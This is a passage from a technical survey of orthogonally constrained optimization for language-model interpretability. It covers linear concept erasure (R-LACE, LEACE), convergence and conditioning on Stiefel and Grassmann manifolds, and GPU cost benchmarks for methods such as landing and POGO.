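| Sentiment, English Twitter (trial set) | 0.624 | 0.621 | 0.637 |
| Sentiment, English Twitter (test set) | 0.600 | 0.608 | 0.636 |
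| Concreteness, English | 0.599 | 0.602 | 0.641 |
| Mean | 0.580 | 0.581 | 0.618 |

The eigenvector solution was as accurate as Densifier's gradient descent and more stable. Dufter and Schütze drew 40 random training lexicons at each of several sizes for the concreteness task. With 512 and 2,048 words, Densifier's scores varied more because performance dropped sharply on at least one sample. Removing the re-orthogonalization step prevented the drop, so the cause was how Densifier enforced the orthogonality constraint.

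The comparison changes both the objective and the algorithm, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the optimizer. It also covers only one dimension. Still, the SVM beats both methods by far more than they differ from each other, which suggests that the choice of loss mattered more than how it was optimized.

DensRay has an even simpler solution when both classes have the same number of words and α₁ = α₂. Let δ be the difference between the class means, and C₊ and C₋ the within-class covariances. The average of ddᵀ is C₊ + C₋ + δδᵀ over different-label pairs and C₊ + C₋ over same-label pairs. Their difference is δδᵀ, so DensRay's matrix is a multiple of δδᵀ and q is δ scaled to unit length. All other eigenvalues are zero, so a second DensRay dimension would be arbitrary.

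### Erasing a concept with a minimax game

Linear concept erasure edits activations so that no linear classifier can recover a property such as gender. Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, treat this as a game between a classifier θ and a projector P that removes k dimensions:

min over θ, max over P of Σₙ ℓ(yₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

For squared loss, "Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure" derives a closed form that removes the single direction Σₙ yₙxₙ. With centred data and two classes, this is again the direction of δ. For logistic loss, where no closed form was found, the paper proposes a relaxation, R-LACE.

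Projectors do not form a convex set, since the average of two different projectors is not a projector. R-LACE therefore replaces the set with its convex hull, the Fantope. For projectors that keep m = d − k dimensions, the Fantope contains all symmetric matrices with eigenvalues between 0 and 1 and trace m. The algorithm alternates gradient steps on θ and P, projecting P back onto the Fantope after each of its steps. The projection subtracts a constant γ from every eigenvalue and clips the results to between 0 and 1, with γ chosen so that the clipped values sum to m. For example, when m = 1, eigenvalues of 1.3, 0.6 and 0.2 give γ = 0.45 and become 0.85, 0.15 and 0. At the end, R-LACE rounds P to a true projector by keeping its top m eigenvectors.

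R-LACE is not guaranteed to find the best projector. Ravfogel and colleagues describe the relaxed game as convex in θ and concave in P. Some algorithms provably solve games of this type, although the alternating steps in R-LACE may not. But for fixed θ, the prediction θᵀPx is linear in P, so the logistic loss is also convex in P, and those guarantees do not apply. This may also explain why the eigenvalues in their test came out close to 0 or 1, because a convex function on the Fantope reaches its maximum at an extreme point, and the extreme points are the projectors. In practice the objective did not converge smoothly. Ravfogel and colleagues periodically froze P, trained a new classifier against it, and kept the P that gave the highest loss.

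R-LACE nonetheless gave good results. On BERT embeddings of short biographies, removing one direction cut accuracy at predicting gender from 99.3% to 52.5%, about the same as always guessing the majority class, while accuracy at predicting profession fell only from 79.1% to 78.9%. Iterative nullspace projection, an earlier method that repeatedly trains a classifier and removes its direction, needed about 100 directions to do the same. On word embeddings, however, nonlinear classifiers still recovered gender with over 90% accuracy after R-LACE.

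### LEACE and oblique projections

*LEACE* (Belrose et al., 2023) proved that the game is unnecessary. No linear classifier can beat a constant prediction under any convex loss if and only if all classes have the same mean activation. Equal means are equivalent to zero covariance between activations and labels, so a linear eraser P works exactly when PΣ_XZ = 0, where Σ_XZ is the matrix of those covariances. For two classes, the condition becomes Pδ = 0. Orthogonally removing a single direction satisfies this only if that direction is δ, which takes two averages to compute.

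LEACE is the eraser that satisfies this condition with the smallest mean squared change to the activations. It whitens the data (rescales it to have unit variance in every direction), projects out the directions that covary with the labels, and undoes the whitening. For two classes and an invertible covariance matrix Σ, the formula simplifies to

r(h) = h − δ · δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)

where μ is the overall mean. Orthogonal removal has the same form without the two factors of Σ⁻¹. Both methods move each activation along δ, but LEACE uses the correlations between features to decide how far. Its projection is therefore oblique in general, and orthogonal only in special cases, such as when the data already have equal variance in every direction.

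Belrose and colleagues illustrate the difference with two features, X₁ and X₂ = X₁ + Z, where X₁ and the label Z are independent and each equal to ±1. The class means differ only in X₂, so orthogonal removal sets X₂ to zero, for an average squared change of 2. LEACE replaces X₂ with X₁, which removes Z just as completely with an average squared change of 1.

In their experiments, LEACE was about 100 times faster than R-LACE. They also erased part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of several language models. In LLaMA 7B, the loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte with LEACE and to 3.24 with an orthogonal method, while erasing random subspaces of the same size left it at 0.69. Both methods remove all linear information about part of speech, so the orthogonal one would greatly overstate how much the model relies on it. Some of the gap may arise because the orthogonal method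 doesn't correct for the mean.

An oblique projection can lengthen vectors. At some layers, repeated LEACE edits made the hidden states grow without limit. Belrose and colleagues fixed this by averaging the LEACE projection with the orthogonal one, in proportions that keep the total variance from increasing. The average still erases the concept because PΣ_XZ = 0 is a linear condition.

*Hidden not Deleted* (2026) quantifies a related trade-off for two unit feature directions with inner product ρ. Removing one by orthogonal projection shrinks the other to length √(1 − ρ²), which is 0.8 when ρ = 0.6. An oblique map can remove the first direction and preserve the second exactly, but it must stretch some vector by at least 1/√(1 − ρ²), which is 1.25 for the same ρ.

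### Extensions and limits

*Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) keeps LEACE's condition and also requires the edit to preserve the covariance between activations and a task label. The solution is again an oblique projection. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that erasing a steering direction by projection is a special case of LEACE for data with mean zero and identity covariance. It also derives an affine edit that switches a concept instead of erasing it, by reversing the sign of the activations' covariance with the concept.

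LEACE has three limitations. First, it guarantees that an attribute is erased overall, but not within each class of a task, a distinction made in *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026). For example, gender could be undetectable across all biographies but detectable among those of nurses. Second, the guarantee applies only to the activations used to fit the eraser. *Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (2026) warns that further training can move the information into directions that a fixed eraser does not remove, and therefore refits the eraser every five epochs. Third, the concept must have few dimensions compared with the activations. *Shared Canonical Component Removal Beyond Expert Views* (2026) gives a case where Σ_XZ is square and invertible, so the only linear eraser sets every activation to zero.

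Protecting against nonlinear classifiers again requires iterative training. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) learns a projector and finds that the concept gets harder to recover as the projector keeps fewer dimensions. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (2026) alternates between two optimization steps, and *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) trains an autoencoder.

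### Checking for a direct solution

A loss that is linear in XXᵀ has a direct solution. It equals tr(XᵀAX) plus a constant for some symmetric matrix A, so the eigenvectors with A's smallest eigenvalues minimize it. Some extensions of this loss remain convex over the Fantope. *Sparse GCA and Thresholded Gradient Descent* (2021) treats XXᵀ as a single matrix and adds a penalty that favours zero entries. *StablePCA* (2025) estimates a subspace shared by several data sources and solves the relaxed minimax problem to its global optimum. The relaxed solution may not be a projector, although *StablePCA* gives a condition under which the relaxed solution also solves the original problem.

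A loss that is quadratic in X may still have no closed-form solution. Procrustes has one because its quadratic term, ‖RS‖², is the same for every allowed R. There is generally none for perpendicular probes when each has its own matrix, as in Σⱼ xⱼᵀAⱼxⱼ, because the top eigenvectors of different matrices need not be perpendicular. DensRay therefore handles several properties one at a time, whereas Densifier can learn them together.

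If computing the loss requires running the language model on edited activations, there is no direct solution. In distributed alignment search, for example, the later layers make the loss a complicated nonlinear function of XXᵀ. A direct solution to a simpler problem, such as PCA on stored activations, can still provide a starting point.

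## Convergence rates and conditioning

When a loss has no direct solution, the running time of an iterative method depends on how far the current iterate is from a solution. General theorems bound how long the gradient can stay large while the iterate is far away, and the spread of curvatures determines how fast the remaining error shrinks once it is close.

### The guarantee for Riemannian gradient descent

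Boumal, Absil and Cartis (2016), in *Global rates of convergence for nonconvex optimization on manifolds*, prove that Riemannian gradient descent with learning rate 1/L finds a point with gradient norm at most ε in no more than

2L(f(X₀) − f*)/ε²

steps. Here f* is a lower bound on the loss, and L limits how far the loss can rise above its linear approximation. For every tangent step Z and retraction R,

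f(R(Z)) ≤ f(X) + ⟨grad f(X), Z⟩ + (L/2)‖Z‖²

Taking the step Z = −grad f(X)/L lowers the loss by at least ‖grad f(X)‖²/(2L). While the gradient norm exceeds ε, each step therefore lowers the loss by more than ε²/(2L), and the total decrease cannot exceed f(X₀) − f*. If f(X₀) − f* = 1 and L = 10, reaching ε = 0.1 takes at most 2,000 steps, and reaching ε = 0.01 takes at most 200,000.

The bound holds from any starting point. Because the Stiefel manifold is closed and bounded, a suitable L exists whenever the ordinary gradient changes at a bounded rate on the matrices with spectral norm at most 1. A loss that runs through a language model with smooth activation functions meets this condition, but one with ReLU units may not, because its gradient can jump. Nobody knows L for a loss that runs through a language model. A backtracking line search, which shortens each step until the loss falls enough,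 gives the same 1/ε² order without needing L, but has to evaluate the loss several times on the same data.

A small gradient does not imply a minimum, since the gradient also vanishes at saddle points and maxima. The Riemannian trust-region method minimizes a quadratic model of the loss within a limited radius. Boumal and colleagues show that it takes on the order of 1/ε³ steps to find a point with both a small gradient and no curvature below −ε.

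### Why there is no global guarantee

In ordinary optimization, convexity guarantees that any point with zero gradient is a global minimum. The equivalent on a manifold is geodesic convexity, which requires the loss to be convex along every geodesic. *On The Convergence of Gradient Descent* (2012) includes the theorem that on a compact (closed and bounded) manifold, only constant functions have this property everywhere. Geodesics on such a manifold continue forever in both directions, and a continuous loss on it is bounded. A bounded convex function on an infinite line must be constant, so the loss is constant along every geodesic. Since geodesics connect any two points, the loss has the same value everywhere. O(d) has two disconnected pieces, and the argument applies to each separately.

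PCA is non-convex but still easy to solve, because its loss is linear in the projector P = XXᵀ. However, Lai, Lim and Ye (2024), in *Grassmannian optimization is NP-hard*, prove that minimizing a general quadratic function of P is NP-hard, even for a single direction (k = 1). The single-direction case can encode a standard NP-hard graph problem, which is to compute the size s of the largest set of nodes with no edges between them. The diagonal entries of P = xxᵀ are pᵢ = xᵢ², which are non-negative and sum to 1. For a graph with adjacency matrix A, the minimum of pᵀ(I + A)p is 1/s.

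Lai and colleagues extend the result to cubic functions on the Stiefel manifold and the orthogonal group. These theorems imply that no fast method works for every smooth loss unless P = NP. They concern the worst case, so they do not show that a typical interpretability loss is hard to minimize.

### Landing, stochastic gradients and variance reduction

Landing steps do not follow the gradient of any function, which makes their convergence harder to prove. Ablin and colleagues solved this with a merit function that decreases at every step if the learning rate is small enough. With G the ordinary gradient and E = XᵀX − I, it is

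f(X) − ½⟨sym(XᵀG), E⟩ + (μ/4)‖E‖²

On the constraint set, the gradient of the merit function's middle term cancels the part of G that points off the set. The proof requires μ to be large enough, and the threshold depends on bounds that users rarely know, so the merit function is more useful for proofs than for monitoring a run. Ablin and colleagues used the merit function to improve the bound on the squared gradient norm after K steps from order K^(−1/3) to order 1/K, with a constant learning rate. The squared constraint violation, averaged over the run, falls at the same rate.

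Papers on landing usually state rates for the squared gradient norm, while papers on retractions often state them for the norm itself. The table gives all rates for the norm and omits constants and logarithmic factors. N is the number of training examples, and an example gradient is the gradient of the loss on one example.

| Method | Main assumptions | Work to reach gradient norm ε | Feasible iterates? |
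| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Riemannian gradient descent | Smooth loss | 1/ε² steps | Yes |
| Gradient descent on a parameterization | Loss smooth in θ | 1/ε² steps, for the gradient in θ | Yes |
| Quadratic penalty | Smooth loss | 1/ε² steps, for the penalized loss | No |
| Landing | Smooth loss, start near the constraint set | 1/ε² steps | No |
| One Newton–Schulz iteration per step | Smooth loss, declining cap on step length | About 1/ε^(8/3) steps | No |
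| Riemannian stochastic gradient | Smooth loss, bounded noise | 1/ε⁴ steps | Yes |
| Stochastic landing | As for landing, bounded noise | 1/ε⁴ steps | No |
| Landing with SAGA | N smooth example losses | N^(2/3)/ε² steps | No |
| RGR-SPIDER | N smooth example losses, bounded gradients | N + √N/ε² example gradients | Yes |
| RGR-SRM | Stream of smooth example losses, bounded gradients | 1/ε³ steps | Yes |

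In the parameterization row, the gradient in θ can be small where the Riemannian gradient is not, and the constant in the penalty row grows with λ.

The Newton–Schulz row comes from a theorem by Su and Huang. Its exponent is worse than that of Riemannian gradient descent because the proof keeps early steps short to control violation of the orthogonality constraint. Their rate near a solution does not have this disadvantage.

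SAGA, SPIDER and SRM are variance-reduction methods, which use earlier gradients to cancel some of the noise in the current one. SAGA stores the latest gradient for every example, which takes about 328 million numbers, or 1.3 GB in single precision, for 10,000 examples and eight columns in 4096 dimensions. SPIDER updates a running estimate by the change in the gradient between successive points and occasionally recomputes the full gradient, so it doesn't have to store one for each example. Yuan and colleagues built the RGR versions of SPIDER and SRM, and their adaptive learning rate for RGR-SPIDER does not require knowing L.

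Variance reduction helps only when the target precision is high. With ε measured in units of the noise in a single example's gradient, the 1/ε⁴ bound without variance reduction exceeds the √N/ε² bound with it when ε is below N^(−1/4), which is 0.1 for 10,000 examples. The gradient averaged over the training data differs from its expected value on new data by about N^(−1/2), or 0.01, so precision beyond that only fits the sample. For ε between 0.01 and 0.1, variance reduction can in principle reduce computation by up to a factor of 100, but the true factor depends on constants that the theorems don't specify.

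Splitting the work among machines also reduces noise. Song, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Retraction-Free and Communication-Efficient Optimization on the Stiefel Manifold*, prove that stochastic landing on n machines needs about 1/n as many steps as on one, even when the machines send compressed gradients. They also show that compressing the gradient directly can make the method stop at a point that is not stationary, even on one machine, because the compressed gradient can be perpendicular to the tangent space. Their method avoids this by compressing only the difference between the current gradient and the previous estimate.

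### Conditioning when finding a top-k eigenspace

Close to a minimum, the condition number κ, the ratio of the largest curvature to the smallest, matters more than the general bounds. We can calculate κ exactly for PCA. Let A have eigenvalues λ₁ ≥ … ≥ λ_d and eigenvectors v₁, …, v_d, and minimize −tr(XᵀAX). The solution is the span of v₁, …, v_k.

Rotate one included eigenvector vⱼ by an angle θ towards an excluded one, vᵢ. Its contribution to the trace changes from λⱼ to λⱼcos²θ + λᵢsin²θ, so the loss rises by

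(λⱼ − λᵢ)sin²θ ≈ (λⱼ − λᵢ)θ²

The curvature in this direction is therefore 2(λⱼ − λᵢ). There are k(d−k) such pairs, one for each dimension of the Grassmann manifold, and they do not interact to second order. The curvatures are thus twice the eigenvalue differences across the cut between included and excluded eigenvectors, which gives

κ = (λ₁ − λ_d)/(λ_k − λ_{k+1})

For eigenvalues 10, 9, 8.9 and 1 with k = 2, the differences between the two largest eigenvalues and the other two are 1.1, 9, 0.1 and 8, so κ = 9/0.1 = 90. With k = 3, the smallest difference is 8.9 − 1 = 7.9, and κ drops to 9/7.9, or about 1.14.

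*Geodesic Convexity of the Symmetric Eigenvalue Problem* (Alimisis and Vandereycken, 2022) proves that the objective's curvature on the Grassmann manifold never exceeds 2(λ₁ − λ_d), so 1/(2(λ₁ − λ_d)) is a safe learning rate. At that rate, each step near the solution multiplies the error in the slowest direction by 1 − 1/κ. Reducing this error tenfold takes about 206 steps for k = 2 and one or two for k = 3. Momentum can make the number of steps grow with roughly √κ instead of κ, but a small eigenvalue gap still slows every first-order method.

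The exact spacing of eigenvalues is special to PCA, but the role of κ is general. Su and Huang assume the Polyak–Łojasiewicz (PŁ) condition near the solution:

f(X) − f* ≤ ‖grad f(X)‖²/(2μ)

where f* is now the loss at the solution. Since a step of Riemannian gradient descent lowers the loss by at least ‖grad f(X)‖²/(2L), it removes at least a fraction μ/L of the remaining gap. At a minimum with positive curvature in every direction, this fraction is of order 1/κ. Su and Huang prove that replacing the retraction with one Newton–Schulz iteration keeps this order. For landing, they cite a local bound that also depends on the strength of the pull. It worsens when the pull is very weak or very strong.

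A small gap is a statistical problem as well as a numerical one. If A is the covariance matrix of N Gaussian samples, the estimated subspace is typically rotated from v_k towards v_{k+1} by about

√(λ_kλ_{k+1}/N)/(λ_k − λ_{k+1})

radians. In the example with k = 2, this is about 16° with 100,000 samples, and getting it down to 1° would take about 26 million. The slowest direction for the optimizer is therefore also the one that the data determine least well. Running the optimizer longer finds the exact answer for the sample, but hardly improves the estimate of the true subspace.

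This uncertainty barely affects the loss. Replacing v₂ with v₃ lowers the captured variance from 19 to 18.9, or by 0.5%. That is harmless for compressing activations, but it matters for interpreting the subspace, because two almost equally good subspaces differ by 90° in one direction. Reporting results for neighbouring values of k can expose the problem.

### Flat directions

On the Stiefel manifold, a loss that depends only on the span of X has k(k−1)/2 directions of zero curvature. These directions rotate the columns within that span, so the minimizers form a continuous set.

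Flat directions do not slow gradient descent, even though a smallest curvature of zero would make κ infinite under its literal definition. The gradient has no component along these directions, so only the nonzero curvatures matter. The PŁ condition can still hold because it compares the loss with the gradient and does not require an isolated minimum. *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima* (2023) shows more generally that four conditions for fast local convergence to such minima are equivalent when the loss is twice continuously differentiable.

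Flat directions cause more trouble for Newton-type methods, which divide the gradient by the curvature. Near a solution, a tiny numerical error along a flat direction can become a large rotation of the basis. The loss may not change, but the linear system is close to singular and the solver may fail. Posing the problem on the Grassmann manifold removes these directions, and a trust region limits the step size. For infeasible methods, Goyens and Feppon show that a landing method with a Newton step for the loss converges quadratically (roughly doubling the number of correct digits at each step) only if the term that pulls it towards the constraint set makes it essentially the same as sequential quadratic programming.

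Almost flat directions are worse for gradient descent than exactly flat ones. Suppose the two columns in the example have weights w₁ and w₂, so that the loss is −w₁x₁ᵀAx₁ − w₂x₂ᵀAx₂. Rotating the columns within their span by θ raises the loss by (w₁ − w₂)(λ₁ − λ₂)sin²θ. With equal weights, this direction is flat and κ = 90. With weights of 1 and 0.99, the coefficient of sin²θ is 0.01, and κ rises to 900 under the canonical inner product. The same can happen with perpendicular probes or steering vectors when two columns have nearly the same function. If the difference between them is meaningless, it is better to learn their span and choose a basis afterwards.

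### Saddle points and local minima

Every local minimum of the PCA loss is global. The stationary points are the subspaces spanned by k eigenvectors. If one includes vⱼ but leaves out some vᵢ with a larger eigenvalue, rotating vⱼ towards vᵢ lowers the loss, and the curvature in that direction, 2(λⱼ − λᵢ), is negative. In the example with k = 2, the six stationary subspaces are one minimum, one maximum and four saddles.

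Training near a saddle can still look converged for hundreds of steps. At the span of v₁ and v₃, the only downhill direction has curvature −0.2, and the safe learning rate is 1/18. A deviation in that direction therefore grows by about 1.1% per step and takes more than 600 steps to grow from 0.001 radians to about 1. The loss hardly changes during most of those steps, so a rule that stops training when the loss plateaus would return the wrong subspace.

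Alimisis and Vandereycken prove convergence for PCA without relying on convexity. The loss is geodesically convex only within a distance of order √(λ_k − λ_{k+1}) from the minimum, so a hundredfold smaller eigengap shrinks that region about tenfold. They prove exponential convergence from starting points outside the region, under conditions that do not depend on the eigengap. If the eigengap is zero, they prove that the loss approaches its minimum at a slower, polynomial rate, but they do not prove that the subspace converges.

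Boumal and colleagues cite work showing that dictionary learning and phase retrieval also have no false minima when suitably formulated on a manifold. Dictionary learning resembles the search for a sparse basis of activations, but the proofs assume data generated from a known kind of sparse model, which real activations may not fit.

No comparable result is known for losses that pass through a language model, such as the loss in distributed alignment search. False minima are certainly possible, since they can occur with a quadratic function of P in two dimensions. Let φ be the angle of a line from the first axis, and let the loss be

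−cos²(2φ) − 0.2cos(2φ)

The global minimum is −1.2 at φ = 0°, but there is another local minimum of −0.8 at 90°. Gradient descent with small steps converges to the worse one from any angle between about 48° and 90°, which covers 47% of random starts.

### Multiple random starts

In that example, ten random starts would almost certainly reveal both minima. If runs reach clearly different losses, some have found poor local minima, are stuck near saddles, or have not converged. Training the worst runs longer or perturbing them slightly helps distinguish these cases.

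If the losses agree, the next step is to compare subspaces, because comparing entries of X is misleading when the loss has flat directions. For two solutions X and Y, the singular values of XᵀY are the cosines of the principal angles between their spans and do not depend on the bases. A few large angles at nearly equal loss suggest a small gap or several distinct solutions. Repeating the run from the same start on resampled data instead measures how much the solution depends on the sample.

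Agreement among a few runs is weak evidence that other starts would lead to the same subspace. If ten independent starts agree, up to 26% of all starts could still lead elsewhere at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this bound to 5% takes 59 agreeing runs, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

Even a very large number of random starts explores high-dimensional space poorly. A random eight-dimensional subspace of a 4096-dimensional space captures on average only 8/4096, or about 0.2%, of the squared length of any fixed vector. Nearly all random starts are therefore almost perpendicular to the target subspace, and if a good solution has a small basin of attraction, they may all miss it. Starting some runs from PCA or a difference of class means tests a region that random starts miss. If one of these runs reaches a lower loss, the solution the random runs agreed on was only a local minimum.

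## Computing cost and head-to-head benchmarks

A method's running time is its number of steps multiplied by the time per step. Each step computes the gradient G, which takes about the same time under every method, and then updates X, so the choice of method noticeably affects the time per step only if the update takes a substantial share of that time.

### Operations per update

Multiplying a d×k matrix by a k×k matrix takes about 2dk² operations, counting each addition and each multiplication as one. The table gives only the largest terms in the operation count for one update, assuming G has already been computed. The two parameterization rows include backpropagation through the parameterization, and the exponential rows are based on ten matrix products per exponential.

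| Method | Thin matrix (k much smaller than d) | Full rotation (k = d) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Riemannian step with QR | 8dk² | 6.7d³ |
| Riemannian step with polar retraction | 8dk² | About 19d³ |
| Riemannian step with Cayley | 8dk² (low-rank form) | 6.7d³ |
| Riemannian step with exponential | 8dk² (low-rank form) | 24d³ |
| Householder parameterization (CWY) | 12dk² | 15d³ |
| Exponential parameterization in PyTorch | 180d³ | 180d³ |
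| Quadratic penalty | 4dk² | 4d³ |
| Landing | 8dk² | 6d³ |
| POGO | 12dk² | 8d³ |

Half of the 8dk² operations for QR project the gradient, and the other half factorize X + Z and form the Q factor. For a thin matrix, the landing method takes four matrix products: XᵀX, GᵀX, and one more with each of G and X. Javaloy and Vergari count five products for POGO, but this becomes four for a square matrix, and six for a thin one if the code avoids building a d×d matrix.

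For eight columns in 4096 dimensions, every method takes between one and three million operations except the exponential parameterization, which works on a full d×d matrix.

### Operation counts and GPU speed

A GPU multiplies matrices quickly because it can split the work into thousands of independent blocks. QR, SVD and matrix inversion are harder to parallelize because many of their operations have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Javaloy and Vergari add that QR and SVD also require communication between the GPU and the CPU.

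Three comparisons show that operation counts can be a poor guide to speed. Ablin and Peyré found a landing step about eight times faster than a retraction on a GPU, although for a full rotation landing and QR take nearly the same number of operations. Lezcano Casado found that the exponential of a large matrix ran faster on a GPU than the Cayley transform, which takes far less arithmetic but requires a linear solve. In *DartQuant*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2025) learn rotations that make a model's activations easier to quantize, or store in fewer bits. They estimate an overhead of 6d³ operations for an iterative Cayley update built from matrix products, and 4/3·d³ for a QR factorization. These counts imply that QR should be 4.5 times faster, but it was only 1.4 times faster. Part of the gap may come from forming Q and backpropagating through the factorization, which their count appears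 to leave out.

The matrix exponential has become much faster in practice. In 2022, Ablin and Peyré reported that PyTorch on a laptop CPU took 100 ms for a 1000×1000 matrix and 800 ms for a 2000×2000 one. Sastre, Faronbi and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Matrix Exponential for Generative AI Flows*, timed PyTorch's function in single precision on an NVIDIA L40S, a data-centre GPU:

| Matrix size | Time |
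| --- | --- |
| 16 to 512 | 0.34–0.40 ms |
| 1024 | 1.08 ms |
| 2048 | 5.69 ms |
| 4096 | 45.48 ms |

The time hardly changes up to size 512 because the GPU spends most of it starting operations rather than doing arithmetic. From size 2048 to 4096, the time grows eightfold, as expected when the amount of arithmetic scales with d³. Sastre and colleagues' own algorithm used nine matrix products and took 33.56 ms at size 4096, which is about 37 trillion arithmetic operations per second.

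### Rounding error

Most training uses single precision or lower, so rounding errors can accumulate over thousands of steps. Ablin and Peyré started from a 100×100 matrix with a small orthogonality error and took one step with each method. The polar retraction almost eliminated the error. The exponential and Cayley retractions left it unchanged when the gradient was small and increased it when the gradient was large. Landing reduced the error when the gradient was small.

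Random submanifold descent (RSDM) does not correct earlier errors either. In Javaloy and Vergari's tests on single matrices, its violation of the orthogonality constraint grew throughout the run. Repeating one test in 64-bit arithmetic stopped the drift, which shows that rounding caused it, but running times rose from about 20 seconds to 500. As with Cayley updates, an occasional QR step should fix the drift with much less computation than 64-bit arithmetic.

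Computing matrix products in 16-bit precision sped up POGO and landing more than the other methods, but raised every method's orthogonality violation by several orders of magnitude. PyTorch has a global setting that lowers the precision of matrix products, and many training scripts turn it on. Checking this setting first can prevent wrongly blaming the optimizer when a learned rotation violates orthogonality.

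The exponential is accurate enough. Sastre and colleagues measured a relative error of 0.003% for PyTorch's function in single precision at size 4096. Their test matrices were not skew-symmetric, so the error for a rotation may differ, but it would have to be hundreds of times larger to reach the 1% violation limit suggested earlier.

### The POGO benchmarks

Javaloy and Vergari compared POGO with RSDM, landing, SLPG, LandingPC (a variant of landing designed for probabilistic circuits) and Riemannian gradient descent using QR. They invented POGO and ran all the tests themselves, on RTX A6000 GPUs. For the two single-matrix problems they tuned each method by hand, and for the neural networks they gave every method the same search budget.

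The single-matrix problems were PCA with a 1500×2000 matrix, where the method had to find 1,500 of 2,000 eigenvectors, and a 2000×2000 Procrustes problem. Each run lasted at most 3,000 steps and stopped early if the loss came within a relative 10⁻⁶ of the optimum. On PCA, POGO and LandingPC finished first, while landing, SLPG and Riemannian descent progressed at similar rates. On Procrustes, POGO and SLPG were clearly fastest, and LandingPC ran for all 3,000 steps. The differences were a matter of seconds, and both problems can be solved directly, without an iterative method.

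The next test trained a vision transformer with 18 orthogonal matrices of size 1024×1024 for ten epochs on the CIFAR-10 image dataset. All methods reached similar accuracy, slightly higher than that of an unconstrained network trained with Adam. POGO and both landing methods took about half as long as Riemannian descent, and POGO finished five minutes before RSDM. RSDM's violation of the orthogonality constraint was about 1,000 times that of Riemannian descent.

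The largest gap appeared in a convolutional network, also trained on CIFAR-10. When the constraint applied to six matrices, the largest 256×2304, POGO trained in 3 minutes, while Riemannian descent and RSDM took twice as long. The other version constrained every 3×3 kernel separately, for a total of 218,624 matrices according to the paper's text or 22,000 according to its figures. POGO again took 3 minutes, while Riemannian descent took several hours and RSDM took 17.

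A QR-based step on 218,624 matrices of size 3×3 needs only about 40 million operations, which a GPU can do in well under a millisecond, so those hours must come from the overhead of handling so many small factorizations. Batched matrix products avoid that overhead. A Gram–Schmidt routine written for 3×3 matrices and applied to all of them at once would probably close much of the gap. Still, a study that learns a separate rotation for each of the 1,024 attention heads in Llama 2 7B could take far longer than the arithmetic requires if it loops over standard library calls.

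The last test trained probabilistic circuits (networks that compute exact probabilities) with 1,048 complex matrices, ranging from 10×256 to 10×10,000. Of all the tests, this one used matrices closest in shape to those needed to learn a few directions in a large activation space. Riemannian descent took an hour and a half, and POGO matched its final performance in half that time. As mentioned earlier, landing got stuck near its violation bound in this experiment. SLPG diverged at a learning rate of 0.0075 and converged slowly at 0.0005. SLPG also needed very small learning rates on the 3×3 kernels, where it was less accurate than POGO. RSDM performed far worse than the others at every learning rate tried.

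POGO's advantage in the convolutional network and the circuits comes partly from its adaptive step size. In both experiments, Javaloy and Vergari combined it with VectorAdam, which scales whole vectors instead of single entries, while the methods it beat had no comparable scaling. When they ran POGO on the circuits with plain gradients and its usual fixed correction, it diverged within an epoch at three of five learning rates, and the other runs did worse than the adaptive version. The benchmarks are therefore good evidence about the time per step but weaker evidence about which update rule finds the best solution.

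### A budget for one interpretability run

Suppose a researcher trains a constrained matrix through a frozen language model with 7 billion parameters and d = 4096, using 800 tokens per batch. The forward pass uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so it takes 2 × 7 billion × 800, or about 11 trillion, operations. The backward pass takes at most another 11 trillion, because a frozen model needs gradients for its activations but not for its weights. It takes less if the edit is in a later layer, since backpropagation can stop there.

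A Riemannian step with QR on a 4096×8 matrix takes about 2 million operations, one ten-millionth of the 22 trillion for the model passes. Starting the GPU operations will take longer than the arithmetic, but probably no more than a few milliseconds. The model passes take about 150 ms at an assumed 150 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic, so switching to landing or POGO would barely change the running time. Ablin and Peyré anticipated this, noting that landing might not be much faster than a low-rank Cayley step on thin matrices.

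**A full rotation.** With the exponential parameterization, PyTorch's default for square matrices, most of the work is in the gradient. As Ablin and Peyré explain, backpropagation through the exponential requires the exponential of a matrix twice as large, so it takes about eight times as long as the forward computation. If G is the gradient with respect to exp(A), the gradient with respect to A is the upper right block of

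exp [[Aᵀ, G], [0, Aᵀ]]

where each inner pair of brackets is a row of blocks. TorchSim's *expm_frechet_block_enlarge* documents the same identity for computing derivatives of the exponential.

With ten products per exponential, the forward and backward computations together take 12 trillion operations, about half as many as the model passes, but they take a larger share of the time because they run in single precision. Sastre and colleagues measured a time of 45 ms. Adding eight times that for the gradient gives about 0.4 seconds per step, compared with 0.15 seconds for the model. This is probably a slight overestimate, because their test matrix had a norm (the largest column sum of absolute values) of 340, while a skew-symmetric matrix that generates a random rotation would have a norm of about 90 and need about two fewer products.

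Over 1,000 steps, the exponential would add about 7 minutes to 2.5 minutes of model time. That hardly matters for one run, but with ten random starts for each of 32 layers, it would add 36 hours to 13 hours of model time.

Several changes reduce this time:

- If only a few columns of the rotation affect the loss, learn only those. The Householder option then avoids the d×d exponential.
- If the loss needs the full rotation, use landing or POGO, whose updates would take roughly 10–15 ms at the speed of Sastre and colleagues' matrix products. A Riemannian step with the exponential as its retraction also avoids the larger exponential, because it never differentiates through the map.
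- If the exponential parameterization stays, wrap each step in PyTorch's `parametrize.cached()`. Otherwise PyTorch recomputes the exponential every time the code reads the matrix, and an edit that rotates a hidden state and then rotates it back reads it twice.
- Use larger batches. Lezcano-Casado and Martínez-Rubio point out that the exponential and its gradient need computing only once per batch, however many examples the batch contains. With 8,000 tokens, the model passes would take 1.5 seconds and the exponential still 0.4.

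Ablin and Peyré observed the same effect of batch size in a small image classifier, where landing saved less time as batches grew. With only four images per batch, landing was about 50% faster than the retractions. Training through the exponential parameterization took roughly ten times as long as with retractions, but it allowed the use of Adam or RMSprop, with which it reached the lowest test error of all the methods.

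### Full rotations on stored activations

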